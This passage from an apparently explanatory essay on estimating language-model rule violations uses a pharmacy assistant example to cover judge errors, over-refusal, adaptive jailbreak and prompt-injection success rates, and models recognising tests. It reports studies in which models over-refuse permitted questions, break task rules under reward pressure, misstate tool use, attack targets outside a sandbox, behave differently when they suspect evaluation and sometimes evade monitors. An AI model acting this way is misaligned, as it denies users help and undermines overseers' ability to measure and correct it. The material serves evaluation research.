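*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses such repeated failures to estimate risks too rare to test directly. It measures how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to the much larger number a model will receive in use. This needs far fewer tests, but it relies on the test queries being representative and the riskiest ones continuing to follow the same pattern.

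### When most flags are false alarms

The pharmacy can't ask a pharmacist to read 300,000 answers, so it will probably use a language-model judge. Suppose the true violation rate is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of violations but also flags 1% of compliant answers. Among 100,000 answers:

- 100 state a dose, and the judge flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 don't, and the judge flags 999 of them.

The judge flags 1,089 answers in all, so the measured violation rate is 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate. Only about one flag in twelve marks a real violation. The judge labels 99% of the answers correctly, but there are so many compliant answers that its errors on them outnumber the real violations.

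Correcting for sensitivity and specificity, as with a win rate, would work here only if the pharmacy knew the false-alarm rate very precisely. If it believed the rate was 0.9% when it was actually 1%, the corrected violation rate would be 0.21%, twice the true figure. If it believed the rate was 1.1%, the corrected rate would be negative. Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 human-labeled compliant answers.

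Having a pharmacist read the 1,089 flagged answers would be much cheaper. This would remove the false alarms but wouldn't find the ten violations the judge missed. To estimate how many violations the judge misses, staff could write a few hundred answers that state doses in different ways and see how many it flags. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes a similar point about drug trials, where a report of no side effects means little unless researchers looked for them thoroughly. If the judge catches 90% of violations and flags none in 500 answers, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.66% rather than 0.6%. If it catches only half, the bound is 1.2%.

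Even judges that usually agree can give quite different violation rates. Larsen had two judges label the same 35,005 answers from two of the models, and they agreed on 89% of them. But one judge labeled 5.6% of the answers as fully complying with the harmful request, while the other labeled 8.3% that way. A single judge can also label identical answers differently. In 154 cases, Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same answer five times, and the second judge's labels were inconsistent in nine of those cases.

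### Rules that a program can check

A program can check some constraints without a judge. IFEval, a benchmark for following precise instructions, uses only instructions of this kind, such as a minimum word count or a required keyword. For a rule like "use at least 400 words", the program makes almost no errors and always returns the same result for the same answer.

A compliance rate depends on whether it counts instructions or prompts. IFEval reports both the share of instructions followed and the share of prompts on which the model follows every instruction. If a prompt has three instructions and a model follows each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all three about 73% of the time.

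The pharmacy's rule is harder to check because it depends on meaning. A search for a number followed by "mg" would miss doses counted in tablets, and it would flag "we stock ibuprofen in 400 mg tablets", which describes a product, not how much to take. The pharmacy could use a program that flags any number, including numbers written as words, along with terms such as "daily" and "twice". This would raise many false alarms, but a language-model judge or a pharmacist could then examine the flagged answers. Staff can also read the program's rules to see what it might miss, which they can't do with a language model.

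### Refusing too much

An assistant that refuses every question has a compliance rate of 100%. The pharmacy therefore also needs to measure over-refusal, the share of permitted requests that the assistant refuses.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 customers ask for a dose. The current assistant gives a dose to 5 of them and refuses 18 of the other 900 customers, who ask permitted questions. The successor never gives a dose but refuses 180 of the 900. The successor is better by compliance rate alone, but it doesn't help one in five customers with permitted questions, and some of them may look for an answer somewhere less reliable.

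The two rates need different test questions. Over-refusal is most likely on permitted questions, such as "Can I take ibuprofen with food?", that resemble forbidden ones. XSTest, a public benchmark, has 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words or otherwise look dangerous, along with 200 unsafe prompts. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that, when people checked the answers, its model wrongly refused 10% of the safe prompts and failed to refuse 4.5% of the unsafe ones. The Safe RLHF model wrongly refused 11.6% and failed to refuse 10.5%. The newer model therefore refused more of the unsafe prompts without refusing more of the safe ones.

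An inaccurate judge can cause over-refusal if developers use it to train a model. In one example from the paper, the Safe RLHF cost model rated an answer about lock-picking as unsafe, although the answer only advised calling a locksmith or waiting. A model trained to lower the cost model's score may learn to avoid the whole subject.

### Reusing the test questions

Suppose the successor states a dose in response to eight questions in the first compliance test. Staff add those questions to the training data with better answers, retrain the model and run the test again. After a few rounds, there are no violations. The pharmacy can no longer claim a bound of 0.6%, because that calculation assumes that the questions did not influence the model. The model may only have learned how to answer those questions.

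Reusing the test set can mislead the pharmacy even if it never trains on the questions. Suppose it tests ten candidates, each with a true violation rate of 0.6%. Each candidate has a 5% chance of passing 500 tests without a violation. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

The pharmacy needs new questions for the final test, as it does when choosing a model by win rate. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues similarly tested their models on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests that they hadn't used to train their reward, cost or chat models or to choose checkpoints. GPT-4o mini judged their model with a constraint on the answers with the highest cost scores less harmful than the Safe RLHF model 29% of the time and more harmful 25% of the time, with the rest tied. Each figure had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points across three seeds, so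 the advantage was much less clear than on the original test, although the two tests used different measures.

New questions don't help much if they closely resemble the old ones. Dai and colleagues' test set included 10% of the prompts from each round of red-teaming, in which researchers tried to provoke harmful answers. They also used successful attacks from those rounds to expand the training prompts, so a good result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of attack. Kaur recommends also testing with types of attack that the developers held back, and having independent bodies keep some test sets private. The pharmacy could ask someone outside the project to write the final questions and keep them from the training team until the test. Some questions could be in other languages, and some could ask for a dose indirectly.

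## From test-set compliance to behaviour in deployment

The pharmacy's successor assistant answered 500 customer questions without stating a dose, which puts its violation rate below 0.6% with 95% confidence. That bound applies to deployment only if the mix of questions, the context in which the assistant receives them, and its behaviour given the same questions and context all stay the same. In practice, all three can change.

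### The mix of questions

Suppose the successor states a dose in 4% of its answers to hostile questions, meaning those from people trying to make it break the rule, and in 0.02% of its answers to ordinary ones. If h is the share of hostile questions, the overall rate is:

violation rate = h × 4% + (1 − h) × 0.02%

| Questions | Hostile share | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, half hostile | 50% | 2.0% |
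| Test set, ordinary questions only | 0% | 0.02% |
| Customer traffic, few attacks | 0.1% | 0.024% |
| Customer traffic, more attacks | 1% | 0.06% |

The half-hostile test overstates the violation rate by a factor of more than 80 when 0.1% of questions are hostile, and the test with only ordinary questions understates it by a factor of three when 1% are hostile. At a million replies a day, a rise in hostile questions from 0.1% to 1% would increase daily violations from about 240 to about 600, even if the assistant did not change.

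The share of hostile questions can also change which model looks safer. Suppose a second candidate states a dose in 1% of answers to hostile questions and 0.05% of answers to ordinary ones. On the half-hostile test, it breaks the rule in 0.5% of answers, compared with 2.0% for the first candidate. In traffic with 0.1% hostile questions, it would break the rule about twice as often as the first. The two would break it equally often if about 1% of questions were hostile.

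The pharmacy should therefore report the two rates separately and weight them by the share of each kind of question in its own logs. The weighting also shows that more testing would help most on ordinary questions. With 40 violations in 1,000 hostile questions, the hostile rate is known to within about 1.2 percentage points, and that uncertainty hardly affects the total because hostile questions make up only 0.1% of the logs. With no violations in 500 ordinary questions, the ordinary rate could still be as high as 0.6%, and almost all of that would carry over to the total.

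Developers often build difficult tests from prompts that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that error rates on such prompts don't represent average traffic. These tests can also make a new model look safer than its predecessor when it is no safer overall, because separately pretrained models tend to fail on different prompts. On one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI says it expected its older models to do worse because the attacks targeted them.

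### Context, long conversations and tools

The assistant answered each of the 500 test questions without any preceding context. In use, it will also have standing instructions, earlier messages and perhaps access to other systems. If the pharmacy connects it to prescription records, it may read "take two tablets twice a day" in a record and repeat it to the customer. The original test couldn't reveal that problem because its questions came without any records.

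Instructions alone can greatly change a model's violation rate. OpenAI tested its models on simulated office tasks with and without a policy that tells them when to ask for confirmation. With the policy, the share of tasks with a harmful outcome fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Users' assistants receive the policy by default, so testing without it would exaggerate the difference between the two models in normal use.

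The same system card reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 attempts. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

Compliance can also change as a conversation goes on. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over conversation turns and categories of harm. The model could have the same average whether its rate was steady or fell in later turns, and an evaluator can distinguish the two by reporting the rate at each turn. The user messages in the test also need to be realistic. OpenAI's mental-health tests use simulated users who react to the model's replies, so the conversation can go wrong in ways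 that a fixed script wouldn't allow.

When a model takes actions, whether a step is allowed may depend on everything it has done before. Shen (2026) built tasks of this kind in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*. One task limited the model's total requests to an outside service, even if it spread them over several accounts. In another, the model had to publish test evidence for the current version of a document. If it published with old evidence, updating the evidence later didn't undo the violation. A judge that read only the final state would miss both kinds of violation.

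Shen then trained a small model by rewarding completed work but not rule-following. The model did more useful work on the first task, partly by exceeding its allowance. On some tasks, the trained model broke the rules although the starting model had not done so in 48 attempts, so the earlier clean result no longer described the model. Training may have amplified a rare behaviour rather than created a new one, because zero violations in 48 attempts only puts the starting rate below about 6%.

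Shen designed these tasks so that breaking the rule always earned a higher task reward, which may not be true of real work. Adding a penalty for violations to the reward helped, even on unfamiliar tasks whose rules changed partway through. The model trained with the penalty completed 89.1% of tasks without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on task rewards alone.

### Customers who adapt

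A customer who doesn't get a dose can ask again. If each hostile question independently has a 4% chance of getting a dose, the chance rises to 56% for someone who asks 20 times. A real attacker may do better by learning from each refusal.

A test for such attackers should therefore measure whether any attack succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. In one test OpenAI reports, automated attackers adjust their approach over several messages, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. The security company Gray Swan tested a related risk, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt, so reporting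 only the per-attempt rate would make the model seem much safer.

A fixed set of attacks can't include methods people invent after release. Once one customer posts a working trick online, the share of hostile questions and their success rate may both rise. The 4% applies only to the attacks in the test, so the pharmacy needs to add new attacks as they appear and measure the rate again.

### New wordings of a constraint

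A model can also learn the particular constraints in a popular test without learning to follow constraints in general. IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, has 25 kinds of constraint, and many developers train on similar ones. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second benchmark, IFBench, with 58 new kinds. One requires a response to contain two statements for every question. To avoid testing models on prompts from their training data, the researchers attached the constraints to 300 unreleased prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

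Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4% on IFEval but 28.9% on IFBench. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval. But they also chose difficult constraints for IFBench, so these scores don't show how much of the gap comes from overfitting.

The training experiments provide better evidence because one of them changed only the numbers in familiar constraints between training and testing. For example, a model might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then be tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained this way consistently did worse than models trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked at least as well as training on the tested range alone.

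Training on a greater variety of constraints also improved compliance with unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning raised the score of the DPO version of Tülu 3 from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. However, its score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures preference, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. The researchers suggest adding a preference reward to balance compliance and preference.

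This gives the pharmacy another reason to include indirect questions in its final test, such as "My leaflet got wet. What did the dosage line say?" Even IFBench covers only some kinds of rule. *LIFT* (2026) classes the constraints in both benchmarks as global, so neither benchmark tests rules that apply to only one part of an answer.

### Models that recognise a test

Even with the same questions and context, a model may behave differently if it can tell a test from real use. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that this ability, called evaluation awareness, has made it harder to test models reliably before release.

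*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 37 open models could tell test conversations from real ones. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Twenty-four models beat chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Some models were mainly recognising the format of benchmark questions. When test and real prompts had the same mix of formats, the best score fell to 0.622.

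The largest of those models had 32 billion parameters. The most capable commercial models are better at this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89 across 12 models, and the newest model from each of the three companies beat its predecessors.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models obeyed 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. The models therefore obeyed no more often when told that the situation was real than when told about a grader, although Nayan and colleagues argue that tests make models look safer than they are. The results also depended on the judge, with significant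 effects in 21 of 140 comparisons using a language-model judge and in one using a keyword search.

*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. This correlation may not be causal, because more obviously dangerous tasks might both look like tests and prompt more caution. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a test, guessed that it was expected to carry out an unsafe instruction, and did so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

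Developers now report evaluation awareness alongside their safety results. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions it significantly more often than earlier models did. It also says that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always put this awareness into words, so counting mentions underestimates it. The evaluation company Apollo Research found such remarks in 41% to 51% of its samples from Astra, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment for this reason.

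Suppose the successor recognises half of the pharmacy's 500 questions as a test and never states a dose in reply to those. Only the clean result on the other 250 is then evidence of how it behaves with customers, and the upper bound doubles to 1.2%. If the successor recognises all 500, the test gives no bound on its behaviour with customers.

Tests can also overstate the danger of deployment, as the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test would if Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they aren't real. Astra often considered during the test that its environment might be simulated, but the institute hadn't yet established how far this belief influenced its actions.

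### Simulating a deployment

Testing on real conversations addresses several of these problems together. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
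2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the judge, and measure how often each behaviour occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

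In the fifth step, the developer finds out whether the forecasts were right, which makes this different from an ordinary safety test. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They used a GPT-5 model as the judge to track 20 behaviours, including hateful content, made-up facts and false claims about using tools.

They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026, then improved the method and registered new forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

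The method made tests much harder to recognise. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ones. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

### How good the forecasts were

Across 60 combinations of behaviour and model, the predicted and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is unsurprising, because common behaviours usually stay common and rare ones stay rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that the rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's.

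Predicting the direction of change is harder. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests on 13 cases in which the real rate of some type of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model broke the rules on those prompts, so they predicted no change. The simulation was right in five cases where the difficult prompts were wrong, and there were no cases of the opposite. A two-sided sign test on those five gives p = 0.06, so the advantage is promising but not certain. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

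The researchers had registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4. The first was that the simulation would forecast rates better than assuming that each stayed the same. It did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average (p = 0.66). These four behaviours show why, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
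| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the rise in lying about tools almost exactly. But it predicted that fabricated facts would become less common, and they became more common. It also underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

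Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better than assuming no change on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the other 9. The choice of baseline partly explains this split, since assuming no change works well when rates change little. A developer also doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change.

The second hypothesis was that the simulation would beat forecasts based on the difficult prompts. It did for six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047). But the researchers had corrected an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the results, and they say this comparison shouldn't count as confirmation.

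The third was that real GPT-5.4 traffic would contain no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate of 0.003% or more. A search of about 700,000 conversations found none. To allow for misses, the researchers assume only that their search finds any behaviour that appears at least ten times. A behaviour at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten new kinds of behaviour, the total risk of missing one is 5%.

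The weak point is the assumption that the search works. The evidence for this is that the search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which that behaviour first appeared. This evidence covers only one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers call it limited.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

A forecast can fail because the simulated conditions differ from real use or because people ask the new model different things. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also having GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. The prompts there are the same, so any difference between the regenerated and actual replies comes from the environment. Any difference between these regenerated replies and the ones GPT-5.4 gave to GPT-5.2's prompts comes from the change in prompts.

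Suppose a behaviour occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies in real use, 15 times when the model regenerates its own conversations, and 10 times when it continues the older ones. The environment error is a factor of 2 and the prompt error is a factor of 1.5, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 3. The errors can also partly cancel. If the older conversations had given 20, the forecast would have been too low by a factor of only 1.5.

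The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mostly from the environment. With a perfect copy of real conditions, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it.

Tools are a harder problem, because a developer can't safely let an unreleased model delete files or send messages on live systems. OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool calls. When the simulating model had all of these, a judge asked to pick the real conversation from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

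OpenAI later used the method on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's. If the flags are independent, the true reduction is probably between 30% and 70%. But the possibility of being tested came up in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. Simulated tools therefore don't remove evaluation awareness. In tasks where the possibility came up in neither model's reasoning, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags.

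The older model's words also remain in the conversation. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that how test-like a conversation seemed still depended on which company's model had originally written it, even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, as OpenAI did.

The ChatGPT forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, software built on OpenAI's models, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't agreed to share their data. People who choose a temporary chat may well ask riskier questions. If the pharmacy also left out attachments, it would miss customers' photos of medicine labels, which are among the most likely places for a dose to appear.

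Outsiders can run a version of the method on public data. With 100,000 WildChat conversations per model, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of cases, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and comes from ChatGPT users, so forecasts based on it may be less accurate for other companies' models or for coding agents.

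The pharmacy can run the simulation on, say, 10,000 past conversations from its own logs. This would estimate everyday violations better than questions that staff invented. It wouldn't show how customers respond to the successor's replies, because each simulation stops after one reply.

### Extrapolating to rare failures

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The extrapolation method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* can look further. For a query that causes the failure with probability p, it computes:

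score = −log(−log p)

Among the riskiest queries, this score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. Along this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 makes the successor state a dose with probability 0.01%, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so with probability 0.1%. The values of −log p are 9.21 and 6.91, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by 0.75. For 10,000 queries, −log p should be about 5.18, which means a probability of 0.6%. For 100,000 queries, it should be about 3.89, or a probability of 2%. The pharmacy could therefore expect to receive a fairly risky question in deployment, even if it had never seen a violation in testing.

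Experiments on dangerous chemical and biological information used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings for those substances, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test that found no failures in 900 queries would give no estimate of the riskiest query's risk.

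Measuring such small probabilities takes either access to the model's token probabilities or many thousands of answers to the same question. The forecasts apply only to queries like those in the sample, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt.

### Releasing in stages and monitoring

A staged release replaces the simulation with real use by a few people. The pharmacy could give the successor to 1% of its customers and have staff check the first 10,000 replies. If none contains a dose, the violation rate for these customers is probably below 0.03%. If the true rate is 0.024%, there is a 91% chance that at least one of those replies will contain a dose. In that case the pharmacy can stop the release before most customers have used the successor.

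OpenAI took a similar precaution internally, restricting access to Astra before letting more of its staff use it for coding. But early users may differ from later ones, and attackers may not arrive until the product is widely available. A small release also reveals only the problems that someone measures. When OpenAI trialled its sycophantic GPT-4o update, it recorded that users liked the update, but it didn't test for sycophancy.

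After full release, developers can monitor the traffic they previously had to predict. They have to keep monitoring because the rates of behaviours change even when the model doesn't. Williams and colleagues found that a behaviour's rate typically varied more from week to week with one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation.

Monitoring prevents violations only if it blocks replies before customers see them, and it misses whatever the judge misses. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools, partly by reading its reasoning. The company reports that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than its predecessor's did, and that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when instructed to. A low rate of flags may therefore mean either that the model behaves well or that the monitor has become worse at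 detecting misbehaviour.

### Why hostile tests are still needed

Ordinary traffic contains too few attacks to show how well a model resists them. If 0.1% of the pharmacy's questions are hostile, a simulation of 10,000 conversations includes about ten. If the model violates the rule on 4% of hostile questions, there is a 66% chance that none of those ten will produce a dose. A thousand hostile questions written for the test would produce about 40 violations, which the staff could study.

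Past conversations also can't cover things the old assistant couldn't do. If only the successor can read prescription records, nobody has yet tried to trick the assistant into revealing them. Some failures are also too harmful to wait for. The UK AI Security Institute found Astra's attacks on outside targets by creating the conditions for them in a simulation where they could do no damage.

Hostile tests show that a failure is possible and whether a defence makes it less frequent, but not how often it will happen in deployment. To forecast that from the 4%, the pharmacy also needs the share of hostile questions in its logs, and it has to revise both numbers when attackers find a more effective method.

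## One published evaluation, recomputed

In 2025, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, whose held-out safety test appeared earlier, reported all three kinds of evidence for High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF): win rates, a constraint test and repeated training trials. They compared it mainly with Safe RLHF, which holds a model's average cost under a limit during training but offers no guarantee about the finished model. The paper omits margins of error, but readers can calculate them because it reports wins, ties and losses separately.

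### How the algorithm works

HC-RLHF follows the Seldonian framework, which *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) proposed as a general way to set up machine learning problems. The user states limits on behaviour, and the algorithm has to respect them with high probability. HC-RLHF does this in four steps:

1. Train a reward model on helpfulness rankings and a cost model on harmfulness rankings.
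2. Split the remaining data into a training set and a safety set.
3. Train the language model to maximise reward under a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost limit. The result is called the candidate.
4. Have the candidate answer the prompts in the safety set and compute an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is within the limit, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

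The bound in the last step is:

upper bound = average cost + t × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, n is the number of safety prompts (4,000 in the paper) and t is about 1.28 for 90% confidence. Suppose the limit is 0 and s is 4. The margin is then 0.08, so a candidate with an average cost of −0.10 passes, while one with an average of −0.05 fails even though its measured average is under the limit.

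The pessimistic limit used in training has the same form with a larger margin:

average cost + K × s ≤ limit

K = 4 × t_B / √B + 2 × t_n / √n

B is the batch size, and t_B and t_n are the multipliers for samples of size B and n. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. The margin has to be larger in training because the model is checked against the limit many times on small batches, and some versions will look safe by luck. With a batch of 128 answers, K is about 0.5. If s is 4, the average cost in training must then be −2 or lower, a margin about 25 times as large as the final test's. A candidate that meets the training limit should therefore pass the test easily.

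### What the guarantee covers

The paper proves that the algorithm has at most a δ chance of returning a model whose true average cost is over the limit. The user chooses δ, which is 10% in the experiments. Returning no solution counts as safe.

The guarantee is that each run has at most a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model, but more than 10% of the returned models can be unsafe. Suppose 100 pharmacies each run the algorithm, and every candidate is just over the limit. About ten candidates will pass by luck, and the other 90 pharmacies will get no solution. Every returned model is then unsafe, although only about 10% of runs returned one. The guarantee also applies only to a single run. If a pharmacy gets no solution and keeps changing the settings and trying again, for up to ten runs in total, it has a 65% chance of eventually passing a candidate that is just over the limit, even if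 it uses new safety prompts each time.

One of the proof's three assumptions is that the average of the measured costs follows a normal distribution. With 4,000 prompts this is usually reasonable, but it can fail if a few answers have extreme costs. Chittepu and colleagues describe an alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a known range for the costs. If costs could run from −20 to 20, using it would widen the margin from 0.08 to 0.68.

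The paper also explicitly assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same after release, and warns that harmful prompts may become more common or that users may reword them to avoid detection. Metevier had already worked on a related problem with Giguere, Brun and Thomas. Their *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022) notes that fairness guarantees often fail when some groups become more or less common in deployment. It presents algorithms whose guarantees survive such a shift, a protection HC-RLHF lacks.

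The most doubtful assumption is that the cost model measures harm. When Dai and colleagues tested their cost models against human labels, the models correctly classified 85% to 96% of answers as safe or harmful, but put only 70% to 76% of pairs in the right order. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) addresses the corresponding problem for rewards, with a method meant to guarantee a model's performance when the true reward function is unknown.

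HC-RLHF also leaves out the part of Safe RLHF's cost training that uses safety labels. Its cost model learns from rankings alone, which don't determine where zero lies, so a limit of zero has no fixed meaning. The follow-up study by Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues also trained its cost model on rankings alone. Its initial SFT model had an average cost of about zero, yet the cost model rated only 55% of the SFT model's answers as safe. On that scale, a model could meet a limit of zero while nearly half its answers counted as harmful.

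Even with a perfect cost model, the limit would still apply to an average, so very harmless answers could make up for harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In the HC-RLHF experiments, the cost model rated 97% to 99% of the new models' answers as safe, and the guarantee permits the other 1% to 3%.

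The pharmacy could still use the procedure if it replaced the cost model with a pharmacist's check for doses and the formula above with the exact bound for rare events. Then 4,000 held-out answers without a dose would put the violation rate below 0.075% with 95% confidence. Under a limit of 0.1%, the successor would pass, but one answer with a dose would raise the bound to 0.12%, and the pharmacy would have to reject the successor.

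### The win rates against Safe RLHF

The percentages in the results table must be in the order lose, tie, win. The caption gives that order, but then describes the cells as showing how often the row's model "wins, ties, or loses". For helpfulness with Llama 3.2 3B, the entry is 30%, 15% and 55%, so counting each tie as half a win, HC-RLHF's win rate is 62.5% under the first order and 37.5% under the second. The second order would also mean that both trained models lose heavily to the SFT model they started from, which contradicts the text.

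Two of the tests used 100 prompts each. The third used a set of prompts in eight safety categories, and its percentages match whole numbers of wins, ties and losses out of 83. Counting ties as half gives these win rates for HC-RLHF:

| Test | Starting model | Win / tie / loss | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Llama 3.2 3B | 55 / 15 / 30 | 62.5% | 54% to 71% |
| Helpfulness | Qwen2.5 3B | 57 / 14 / 29 | 64% | 55% to 73% |
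| Harmlessness | Llama 3.2 3B | 46 / 25 / 29 | 58.5% | 50% to 67% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen2.5 3B | 49 / 18 / 33 | 58% | 49% to 67% |
| Safety categories | Llama 3.2 3B | 23 / 46 / 14 | 55% | 48% to 63% |
| Safety categories | Qwen2.5 3B | 29 / 37 / 17 | 57% | 49% to 65% |

The lead in helpfulness is clear on both starting models. The lead in harmlessness, which is the point of the method, is borderline on one model and compatible with no difference on the other. The results on the safety categories are compatible with no difference on either model. The paper also reports that HC-RLHF did at least as well as Safe RLHF in all eight categories, but each category has only about ten prompts, so the margin of error for each is around 20 points.

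All six win rates are above 50%, which is somewhat better evidence than any one of them alone. But the six results aren't independent, because the three tests on each starting model compare the same two trained models and use the same judge.

The comparison with the SFT model is much more convincing. With Llama, HC-RLHF won 88% of comparisons on helpfulness and 89% on harmlessness, with margins of about 6 points. Safe RLHF also beat the SFT model easily, so these results show that training with a cost limit works but provide little evidence about whether the new version works better.

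The intervals don't allow for variation between training runs. The follow-up study trained several new models with three seeds each and compared them with Safe RLHF on harmful requests. Its results imply that the win rate's standard deviation across seeds was about 2 to 7 points, depending on the version of the method. A standard deviation of 2 points for the HC-RLHF models would barely change the interval for helpfulness with Llama, but 7 points would widen it to about 46% to 79%, and even the paper's clearest advantage could then be due to a lucky run.

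The judge is GPT-4 in the main text but GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, in the appendix. It scored each answer on a scale that went up to 10, and the answers appeared in random order. But the instructions for helpfulness rewarded depth of explanation, and those for the safety categories asked the judge to rate the level of detail, so longer answers may have had an advantage. A length-controlled win rate or a few hundred human comparisons would help show whether they did.

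### The larger figures for helpfulness

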